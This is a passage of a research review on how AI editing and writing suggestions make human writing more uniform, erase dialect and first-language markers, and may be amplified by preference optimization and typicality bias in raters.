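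Part of the effect might also come from the way van Nuenen calculated perplexity. GPT-2 processes text as tokens, and some long words are split into several. Suppose an editor replaces a one-token word with 8 bits of surprisal with a two-token word whose tokens have 9 bits and 1 bit. The new word is less predictable, at 10 bits in total, but the average per token falls from 8 bits to 5. If this were the main cause, the model with the most elaborate vocabulary should show the largest fall in perplexity, but Gemini raised lexical diversity and richness the most and lowered perplexity the least.

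That contrast suggests that elaborate vocabulary makes text somewhat less predictable. GPT-5.4 may have gained the most predictability because it tidied the stories while changing their vocabulary less than the other two models did. With only three models, this is a guess, and van Nuenen did not separate the causes of the fall in perplexity.

*Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found the same combination as his study when it compared human abstracts with abstracts that a Llama model wrote for the same task. The model's abstracts were much more predictable than the human ones, and they had the highest type-token ratio in the comparison, at 0.88. Llama's rephrasings of existing text were also far more predictable than the originals.

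Studies more often find higher lexical diversity in model text than in human text. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), texts that models wrote from scratch averaged 43.0 on a moving-average measure of diversity, and human texts averaged 38.5. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used a different measure, Simpson's D, and found that human scientific writing tended to be more varied than text that models had modified, though not consistently. So whether an editor enriches or narrows an author's vocabulary can depend on the measure as well as the model.

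### One polished register?

Most of the changes in van Nuenen's stories moved them toward the polished prose of published books and articles. The models reduced or replaced contractions, short words and first-person pronouns, which are typical of speech. The edited prose is better described as polished than formal, because the models also added emotion words and dashes, which are rare in official reports.

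If models pull texts toward a particular register, they should change a text less when it is already close to that register. Huang and colleagues found an example in scientific papers, the only collection in which the model did not spread its word choices more evenly over the common vocabulary. The α for frequent words was 0.885 before paraphrasing and 0.887 after. They suggest that scientists already choose precise words.

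If model editors pull texts toward one register, they should also make some very formal texts less formal. Van Nuenen sees this in contractions, which became less common in the oral histories but slightly more common in the more formal Hippocorpus recollections.

His figures don't fully fit that summary. The rise in the recollections comes from the GPT-5.4 results, while another set of figures in the article shows a small fall of 0.11 standard deviations, compared with falls of 0.53 for the Reddit posts and 1.15 for the oral histories. GPT-5.4 also added contractions to the Reddit posts, even though their originals had the highest rate, at about 4.2 per hundred words, compared with 3.5 for the oral histories and 2.8 for the recollections. A model moving every text toward the same rate would have removed contractions from the Reddit posts first.

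The other 12 features moved the same way in all three kinds of text. It is therefore fairly clear that the models push personal stories toward polished written prose, but less clear that they would make an overly polished text less polished.

### Following single words through an edit

No published study appears to have collected unusual words (such as "sulked" for a kettle), metaphors, idioms or coinages from authors' drafts and checked what a model editor did to each one. So there is no figure for model editors comparable to Kenny's finding that translators normalized 44% of one-off creative words.

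Huang and colleagues' lists of words that became more or less frequent come closest to answering this, but they give only totals for whole collections. If "humiliated" appears less often after paraphrasing, the model may have replaced it with "embarrassed", used a livelier phrase, or cut the whole clause. The totals also don't show whether the writer chose "humiliated" with care or used the first word that came to mind. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much revision changed the mix of words in student essays. The average divergence was 0.476 when models revised and 0.2 to 0.3 when the students did, but this measure doesn't identify which words changed either.

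Whole-text averages can be the same even when editors treat marked words very differently. In the earlier example, changing "sulked" to "simmered" lowered surprisal by 6 bits. Gemini's edits lowered perplexity from 22.8 to 21.8, or about 0.065 bits per token. If a typical story has 280 tokens, that comes to about 18 bits, the same as three such word changes. GPT-5.4's larger reduction comes to about 102 bits, or 17 such changes.

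The averages don't show that the reduction in bits came from marked words. GPT-5.4 could have kept every metaphor in a story and cut 102 bits by correcting its grammar and punctuation. Gemini could have cut 72 bits by replacing a dozen striking phrases, then added 54 back by using less predictable words elsewhere.

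## Do different authors become more alike, and like whom?

Authors usually become slightly more alike when a model edits their writing. The edited texts tend to differ from one another less than the drafts did, and a classifier can infer less about who wrote them. They converge on polished standard English, which is closer to some people's ordinary writing than to others'.

### Two thousand texts before and after

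The largest body of evidence comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Its most direct test of whether differences between authors level out used 1,000 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum and 1,000 computer science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrote each text under two prompts. One asked the model to rephrase the text. The other asked for "the best syntax and grammar" and any other necessary revisions, so it allowed much more than correcting errors.

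They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five features. Four concern vocabulary: the type-token ratio, the number of words used only once, and two measures of how evenly a text spreads its words. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence. They then compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

| Change in variance | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, grammar |
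|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

The variance fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the fall was statistically significant in all but one of those, Gemini's rephrasing of the stories. In the remaining comparison, Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied under the grammar prompt, though it made the stories more uniform under the same prompt. The increase was not quite significant by Levene's test, but an estimate from repeated resampling suggests that it was real.

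Variance is a squared quantity, so these percentages look larger than the changes would feel to a reader. When variance falls by 25%, a typical text moves only about 13% closer to the average.

Sourati and colleagues also tried ten other prompts with GPT-3.5, and all made the Reddit stories significantly more uniform. A prompt for plain language reduced the variance by 27%, and one for academic style reduced it by 18%. Plain and academic prose are opposite styles, so an editor can evidently make authors more alike whichever style it moves them toward.

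The results were less consistent for other kinds of text. Speeches by members of the US Congress became 23 to 58% less varied, depending on the model and prompt. But GPT-3.5 left the variance of student essays practically unchanged under both main prompts. In a collection of responses to news articles, none of the six comparisons was significant, but the collection had just 57 authors, so only large effects could be detected.

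Like the type-token ratio, the complexity score depends partly on length. A model that expanded short texts and trimmed long ones would make the scores more uniform even if it didn't change the authors' habits of word choice. All three models are also several generations old, although van Nuenen found the same tendency in current ones.

### Cues to age, party and personality

Sourati and colleagues tested whether the lost differences had carried information about the authors, which a fall in variance alone does not show. They used texts by people whose traits they knew from other records. Some were speeches by 710 members of Congress, with each speaker's age, gender and party. Others came from students, Facebook users and online workers who had completed questionnaires on personality, moral values or empathy.

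The researchers trained classifiers on original texts to predict each trait, then tested them on held-out originals and on rewritten versions of those originals. The table below gives their accuracy as F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect prediction. The last column shows how much of their advantage over random guessing the classifiers lost on the rewritten texts.

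| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

F1 fell by about six points on average. Every trait could still be predicted better than chance, though age only barely. One moral value, concern about caring for others, became easier to predict after rewriting.

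The classifiers' loss of accuracy can't all be attributed to authors becoming more alike. The classifiers were trained only on unedited texts, so a shift shared by all the authors could mislead them, just as it can spoil the matching of edited texts to their originals. A second classifier trained on the edited texts would detect any differences that remained. Without one, the figures combine the effects of the shared shift and a real loss of differences.

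A further analysis by Sourati and colleagues avoids this problem. They correlated the use of certain kinds of words with each trait, first in the original texts and then in the rewritten ones, and a shift that affects everyone equally does not change a correlation.

Some links between authors' traits and their word use weakened after rewriting. Men and women in Congress differed in their use of negative emotion words by 0.25 standard deviations before rewriting and 0.09 after. The correlation between age and words about the future shrank from −0.09 to −0.04. Others barely changed. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.19 before rewriting and 0.20 after, and the one between religious words and a concern for purity was 0.21 both times.

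Sourati and colleagues count several more links as lost because they were statistically significant before rewriting and not after. But the correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Both links were very weak to begin with and hardly changed. The word counts therefore support a selective and rather modest loss of cues.

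### Older, male and Democratic

When rewriting turned a classifier's correct prediction into a wrong one, the new prediction was more often "older" than "younger", "male" than "female" and "Democrat" than "Republican". The imbalance was large for party and age and small for gender. Rewriting also tended to make the classifiers rate writers as less extraverted, more agreeable and more open to experience, with stronger moral concerns but less empathy.

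Sourati and colleagues say the resulting style resembles that of older, male, politically liberal people. But the labels for age, gender and party all come from speeches in Congress, so "older" means like an older member of Congress. They inferred "liberal" from party membership, and the collection they drew on goes back to the nineteenth century, when the parties stood for different things.

The models may be moving texts toward one register that the classifiers associate with older Democrats. This is a simpler explanation than imitation of older Democrats, which the result does not establish. The rewritten texts had fewer pronouns, swear words and conversational words such as "yeah" and "um". If younger speakers in the training data were more casual, a classifier would tend to label any tidied speech as an older person's. The result also doesn't establish whether human readers would form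 the same impressions of the authors.

### Traces of a first language

Other evidence suggests that the group authors appear to move toward depends on the classifier. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) used 450 essays by English learners, 50 for each of nine first languages. The researchers masked names, places and non-English words, then had GPT-4o predict each writer's first language from the original essay and from each of four edited versions.

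| Version | First language identified | Word changes relative to the human correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 13.0% |
| Minimal correction by human experts | 85.1% | none, by definition |
| Minimal correction by a specialized program | 84.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to correct the grammar | 64.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to rewrite but keep the meaning and tone | 28.7% | 54.2% |

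Guessing at random would succeed about one time in nine. When human experts corrected the errors, the success rate fell by only about four percentage points, so most of the cues were not errors. GPT-4o-mini removed far more of the cues, even when the request mentioned only grammar. This is some of the best evidence that error correction cannot explain all the convergence. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the experts had to keep their changes to a minimum and the model didn't. GPT-4o-mini is also no longer a current model.

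In one essay, a native Hindi speaker repeatedly introduced statements with "As we know" and wrote of wanting "to live well in this world". Both habits remained after the grammar correction, and GPT-4o still identified the writer's first language as Hindi. The full rewrite used "As we know" less often and replaced the literal phrases with more idiomatic ones. GPT-4o then guessed Chinese, with low confidence.

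When GPT-4o couldn't clearly identify the native language behind a rewritten essay, it tended to guess Spanish. A second classifier, Qwen3.6-Plus, showed a similar drop in accuracy, from 75.6% to 25.3%, but usually defaulted to Chinese. Because the defaults differed, they don't show that GPT-4o-mini makes learners write like Spanish or Chinese speakers. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that each classifier associates generic learner English with the group most common in its training data. The labels "older", "male" and "Democrat" may have arisen in a similar way.

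### Regional and social varieties of English

Many learners would be glad to lose the traces of their first language, but speakers of established varieties of English are not making mistakes when they use local expressions. "Do the needful" is a normal request in Indian English, and "lah" softens or strengthens a statement in Singapore.

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, checked whether such expressions survive editing. They compiled a list of 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and found 624 instances of them in emails, news articles and social media posts. They then asked five small open models to edit each text to make it "more professional & grammatically correct".

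The models removed 53% of the markers. The rate was 72% for markers of politeness and social position, such as "Respected Sir", 56% for grammatical constructions, such as "discuss about", and 37% for vocabulary. "Kindly" typically became "please", and "revert back" became "respond". The abstract gives an overall erasure rate of about 10%, but that figure averages over texts and prompts and apparently includes many texts that had no markers.

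Navneet and colleagues also did not report how often the models replaced ordinary words in the same texts, so heavy rewriting alone could account for much of the 53%. The request for a professional tone invited changes to forms of address, which may help explain why politeness markers were preserved least often. Each model has only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use, so the rates may not apply to leading chatbots.

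The evidence on African American English is only indirectly relevant to editing, because it concerns how models continue a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a version in standard American English. The researchers gave six open models the first part of a tweet and measured which of the two endings each model preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Overall, all six favored the standard endings, even when the opening was in the dialect. The preference was strongest around grammatical features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody".

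A model editor with this preference would tend to standardize the dialect. But people wrote the tweets and Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote the standard versions, so some of the preference may be for machine-written wording rather than the standard dialect. A paired test of editing would need to give the model drafts by speakers of the dialect and ask it to correct only what those speakers would call errors.

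### Suggestions that arrive while someone is writing

An editor receives a draft in which the author has already chosen what to say and how. A program that suggests the next few words influences both choices while the author is still making them. Such *co-writing* can therefore change the subject of a text as well as its style, and nobody can compare the result with the draft the author would have written alone.

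Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, then wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to see suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key. Among those who saw suggestions, GPT-4o's text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

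The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 means identical. Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less.

To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. Suggestions brought Indian writers 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted Americans, and American writers 0.12 closer to unassisted Indians. The tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent even though the essays came from 118 people, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 is less certain than it looks.

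Agarwal and colleagues trained one classifier to guess the writer's country from essays written without suggestions, and another from essays written with them. The first was right 90.6% of the time and the second 83.5%. Training a separate classifier for each condition avoids the problem in the study of personal traits.

The classifier's accuracy fell much more for the emails, from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always answering "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time in the group with suggestions, so the classifier was only five percentage points better than that. Emails about leave seldom mention festivals or food, so the drop points to a change in style. Better grammar does not seem to explain it, since the errors counted by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both countries.

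The other tasks show changes in content, which an editor would be less likely to make. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first for a festival and pizza or sushi first for a food. Three essays by Indian participants were about sushi, all written with suggestions. Participants who chose an Indian subject also wrote about it differently when they had suggestions. One unassisted essay about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, while an assisted one said the day was "filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday.

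Sometimes the model writes the draft and a person edits it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants tried to give a model's drafts their own style. They evidently restored some of their habits, since their edited versions had five times as many contractions as the drafts. But they left much of the model's typical vocabulary in place. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared 15 to 30 times in drafts that participants could edit, and they removed each word only twice.

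Models can also influence writers before they write anything, by supplying ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two experiments on this. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Barrett Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model converged as a group, although each of them felt more productive. These findings are about what people write rather than how they phrase it. A test of ideas would not detect an editor that kept each author's plot but made their sentences more alike.

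### Trends in published writing

If millions of people use model editors, the effects might be visible in published writing. Sourati and colleagues looked for them in 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 arXiv abstracts and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites. They calculated how much the complexity scores varied each month from January 2018 and tested whether the trend changed when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

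Variance fell faster in all three collections after ChatGPT's launch. It was already falling among the abstracts, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. The Reddit stories showed no clear trend before the launch and a decline after it. Only Patch had a significant immediate drop. The evidence for a continuing decline there is borderline, and the data end in November 2023, after only a year of ChatGPT's use.

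The researchers also used the program Binoculars to estimate what share of each month's texts a model had written. They then ran a Granger causality test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond those based on the second series' own past. The share of machine-written text helped predict later variance for arXiv and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit test is weaker than its low p-value suggests, because it used 20 months of past values for each series and so had to estimate about 40 quantities from about 60 months of data.

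After ChatGPT's release, the average of the complexity measures rose while the differences between texts shrank. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a news summary for journalists, incorrectly reports that the use of models continued to reduce the complexity of language, apparently confusing a fall in variance with a fall in complexity.

The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict with the study of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Kosch and colleagues analyzed all 14,262 papers in its 44 proceedings from 1982 to 2026. They found that between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, words became 5% longer and lexical diversity rose by 19%, while sentence length varied within papers as much as before. They conclude that the prose did not become more uniform and that their results contradict the claim that models reduce linguistic diversity.

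But papers can each use a richer vocabulary and still become more similar to one another, and Sourati and colleagues found both changes together. The CHI study has only one direct test of whether papers share more wording, the percentage of four-word sequences that occur in at least two of 25 sampled papers. This averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise is slight evidence of convergence from 2021 to 2025, but there is no such evidence for 2026.

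The long-word share began to climb in about 2021 and average word length in about 2022, but CHI 2024, with papers submitted in September 2023, was the first CHI conference whose authors could have made wide use of ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues infer that language models accelerated a change already under way. This is reasonable, though most of the change came after 2023. The typical word length was 5.3 letters in 2020, 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. Lexical diversity was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2020, then rose by 40% by 2026.

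The CHI papers also suggest that the models' preferred style changes over time. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that newer models stopped producing some of the words that had become notorious. If so, authors who used a model in 2024 converged on a somewhat different vocabulary from those who used one in 2026.

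### What the trends can show about cause

A trend can show when published writing changed, but it is much weaker evidence of why. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, just as the words in its papers began to get longer. It also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which must have brought in many new authors. Kosch and colleagues found the same rise in word length among short and long papers, so paper length is not the cause, but they did not follow individual authors over time. On Reddit, the people who post stories may also have changed.

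Even if language models caused a trend, they may not have done so through editing. Binoculars is most reliable for texts that a model wrote almost entirely, so the link that Sourati and colleagues found may reflect generated stories more than edited ones. People may also pick up words and habits from the machine-written text they read.

A lack of convergence in a whole field would not show that editing leaves authors' differences intact, either. When only some authors use a model, the variance of the whole collection has three parts:

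total variance = (1 − p) × V₀ + p × V₁ + p(1 − p) × D²

Here p is the share of texts that a model has edited, V₀ is the variance among unedited texts, V₁ is the variance among edited ones, and D is the distance between the two groups' averages. Suppose V₀ is 1, and editing reduces the variance to 0.75 and moves the average by 1. If half the authors use the editor, the total variance is 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 1.125, so the field looks more diverse than before because it now contains two distinct groups. If everyone uses the editor, the total variance falls to 0.75.

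So the variance of writing in a field can rise while people are adopting model editors and fall once most people use them. The paired experiments are better evidence of what editing does to a set of texts. To find out how much of the change in published writing came from editing, researchers would need to follow the same authors over the years and know which of their texts a model had edited.

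## Does preference optimization make the pull stronger?

Preference optimization probably makes the pull stronger, though no one appears to have tested this on editing. The experiments on edited stories, essays and abstracts used finished chatbots, and van Nuenen says that his design cannot isolate the cause of the changes he found. The support for a stronger pull therefore comes from a mathematical argument and from studies of other tasks, in which models mostly wrote from scratch.

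### What prediction alone would do

An editor that had only learned to predict text could still correct a draft, by treating it as a noisy version of the text the author intended. Engineers have long built spelling correctors this way. For each possible wording, the corrector multiplies two probabilities:

p(intended | draft) ∝ p(intended) × p(draft | intended)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how likely an author is to intend that wording in that place. The second is how likely an author with that intention is to write what the draft contains.

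Suppose the draft of a story reads "The kettle sulked on the hob", where "simmered" is ten times as probable as "sulked" after "kettle". Authors who mean "sulked" almost always write "sulked", so its second factor is close to 1. A good editor of this kind keeps "sulked" if fewer than one in ten authors who meant "simmered" would have written "sulked" by mistake. The true figure must be tiny, because the two words neither look nor sound alike, so the editor leaves "sulked" alone even though it is the less expected word.

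The same editor would correct "simmerred", because people often type that spelling but hardly ever intend it. It might also change "reoccurring" to "recurring", as GPT-5.4 did in van Nuenen's study, because writers sometimes type "reoccurring" when they mean "recurring".

A chatbot does not calculate the two factors separately, but training on drafts and their corrections would lead it to approximate the result. It would overcorrect if it overestimated how often authors make mistakes. For example, if it estimated a one in five chance that an author who meant "simmered" would write "sulked", it would judge "simmered" twice as likely as "sulked" to be the intended word. A model trained mostly on corrected essays by language learners, who choose wrong words fairly often, could overestimate how often a novelist does the same.

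The effect also depends on the request. When someone asks for polish, the editor treats the draft as a rough version of finished prose, and the second factor becomes the chance that "simmered" in the finished prose was "sulked" in the draft. That must be more likely than writing "sulked" by mistake for "simmered", so even this editor would keep fewer unusual words when polishing than when correcting.

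### How training on preferences could amplify the pull

In preference optimization, the reward is a score that stands for people's judgments, and the reference model is the version from which this stage starts. Developers adjust the model to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The distance is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the model's outputs, where π is the new model's probability for an output and π_ref is the reference model's. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) β sets the strength of the penalty for straying. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another brings no gain, so any extra reward an output earns must exactly balance its extra penalty. That happens when β × log(π / π_ref) equals the reward plus a constant, which gives

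π(output) ∝ π_ref(output) × exp(reward / β)

When β is small, small differences in reward can have large effects. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), for example, used a β of 0.1, at which a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an output's odds by about 2.7. Like most of the experiments described below, that one used direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum but learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate model of people's judgments.

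Now suppose that raters slightly prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and represent it by adding a term to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log π_ref(output)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(output) ∝ π_ref(output)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

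If two answers are equally good, they differ only in the first factor. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was ten times as probable as the other becomes a hundred times as probable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more judgments would not help, because a larger sample of biased judgments has the same bias.

### How strong is typicality bias?

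Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They used 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with probability measured using two base models (models trained only on prediction). The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one answer was more probable by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful rose by 42 to 47%.

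Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that gives the same facts, and raters would be right to prefer it. Some of the estimated bias may therefore be good judgment about qualities that the correctness ratings didn't measure. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues could not control for correctness there, and GPT-4 had made the judgments in one of the four.

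Zhang and colleagues estimated α = 0.57 from the *average* log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so α must be converted first. In an answer of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then only 1.06, and an answer twice as probable as its rival becomes 2.08 times as probable. Without the conversion, the exponent would be 6.7, and the same answer would become about a hundred times as probable as its rival.

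The measured bias would hardly affect a rater's choice between two long passages that differ only in one unusual phrase, such as a sulking kettle. It matters more when the passages differ throughout. If one version raises the log probability of each of its 100 tokens by 0.3, the same bias multiplies its odds of being preferred by about 5.5. Raters with this bias could therefore favor a page that was smoother in every sentence.

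### Why editing is different

The derivation has another gap when the task is editing, because π_ref is the probability of an answer *given the request*. A request for a poem about a kettle makes familiar kettle poems probable, but a request to edit a draft includes the draft, so a probable answer copies most of it. Strengthening what the reference model already favors would then favor keeping the author's words.

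The pull returns if raters reward text that sounds familiar by itself, whatever the draft contained. The bias then multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a different quantity:

π(edit) ∝ π_ref(edit | draft) × p(edit)^(α/β)

where p(edit) is the probability of the edited text to someone who never saw the draft. Suppose that the reference model keeps "sulked" 80% of the time and changes it to "simmered" the other 20%. Suppose also that, in this context, "sulked" has a probability of 0.01 and "simmered" 0.10. With α/β = 1, keeping gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and replacing gets 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020. The share of edits that keep "sulked" falls to 0.008 / 0.028, or 29%.

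The table shows how often the trained editor would keep "sulked" under each assumption about raters. The probabilities are hypothetical, not published results.

| α/β | Raters favor edits that are probable given the draft | Raters favor text that sounds familiar by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 80% | 80% |
| 0.06 | 81% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 56% |
| 1 | 94% | 29% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |

The same bias can make an editor more faithful or much less faithful, depending on what raters compare. The difference is negligible in the row for 0.06, which is roughly the value the HelpSteer estimate implies for a 100-token passage with β at 0.1.

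Raters may also mark an edit down for changing something without permission, which would add a reward for keeping "sulked", but only if they check the edit against the draft rather than skim two polished paragraphs and choose the one that reads better. No study appears to have measured which they do. Developers can also use preference optimization to train for restraint, and Staruch and colleagues cite a version designed for minimal edits. The theory therefore predicts a stronger pull only for certain kinds of judgment.

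### What raters and reward models prefer

To look for the origin of overused words, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and the other had been through instruction tuning and preference optimization. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it also used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

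Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like the overused words. They had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of these words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded almost half of the participants, mainly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

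Even a preference this slight could have a visible effect. It corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, a model that was initially equally likely to produce either version would, at the optimum, produce the preferred one 72% of the time.

The evidence that the preference exists is weaker than it looks, though. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, but the very large test statistic they reported compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and chance could easily produce it. Raters also chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared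 with 54.5% for the other pairs.

If raters like learned-sounding words such as "nuanced", that preference is separate from typicality bias, which reinforces what the reference model already favors. Base Llama hardly ever wrote "nuanced". The preference for such words belongs in the formula's term for true quality, whether or not they improve the text. Together, the two preferences could explain why van Nuenen's edited stories became both more elaborate and more predictable, but no one has tested this explanation.

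Developers often use automatic judges in place of people, and these judges have their own biases. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which critics regard as a sign of machine writing in both Chinese and English. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. In 53% of the classified cases, the phrase was correct but unneeded, usually because nothing in the context had suggested X or because the text had already ruled X out.

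Peng and colleagues then gave five reward models (programs that predict people's ratings) each answer in two versions, the original and one with the phrase reordered as "Y, not X". This resembles a choice between two edits of one sentence, because the rest of the answer stays the same. Where the phrase was unneeded, three of the models scored the original higher in 68 to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, and the fifth tended to score the reordered version higher. The first three still favored the original when the researchers limited the test to pairs with identical scores for general quality.

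In two public collections of preference data, the preferred answers contained the phrase 15% and 26% more often than the rejected ones. The phrase also became more common after instruction tuning in all five families of open models examined, and rose again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version. Ten of the 12 open models still used it less than people did, so the rise in these models is much smaller than the commercial models' excess over human use. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the English version of the habit to human feedback, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it did not compare base models with tuned ones.

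### Base models and finished chatbots

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, a base model, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written alone, while GPT-3 had no such effect. The difference came mainly from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the parts that people wrote themselves were as varied as before. A model that edits a draft, however, may leave none of the author's text unchanged.

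InstructGPT had also learned from examples of good responses, so this comparison can't separate preference optimization from instruction tuning. The same problem affects most comparisons of base models with chatbots. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Alex Reinhart and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts and asked for the next 500. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that the tuned models used present participial clauses (as in "She left, closing the door") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives 1.5 to 2 times as often. Base Llama models came closer to human writing than their tuned versions did.

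*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reached a similar result with measures of register. Base Llama 3.1 matched human texts best overall, and davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did very well. The study suggests two possible reasons for davinci-002's success. It had no instruction tuning or training on feedback, and it was the last model tested whose training text did not include the output of earlier language models. A newer base model may therefore have picked up some chatbot style just by learning to predict text that included such output.

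In the earlier study *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) ran two versions of Llama 2 on 10,000 human abstracts and on abstracts that ChatGPT had written from summaries of them. They measured entropy per word, which is lower when a text is easier for the model to predict.

| | Human abstracts | ChatGPT's abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 2 | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2 after tuning | 1.051 | 0.886 |

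The two sets were about equally predictable to the base model, but ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable to the tuned model, even though a different company had built ChatGPT. So, at least for abstracts, measured predictability depends partly on whether the model used to measure it had training similar to ChatGPT's. This doesn't explain Van Nuenen's result, because he used GPT-2, a base model, and the edited stories were still more predictable to it. Editing may have made his stories more predictable by correcting errors, since published abstracts have fewer errors to correct than his stories did.

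Juzek and Ward also checked whether ChatGPT could have picked up its overused words from ordinary text. The words were far more common in its output than in Wikipedia, news text or scientific abstracts. They found no sign that the words are especially common in any one variety of English, including Nigerian English, which some commentators had suggested as the source. It is therefore unlikely that ChatGPT overuses these words simply because it learned to predict ordinary text.

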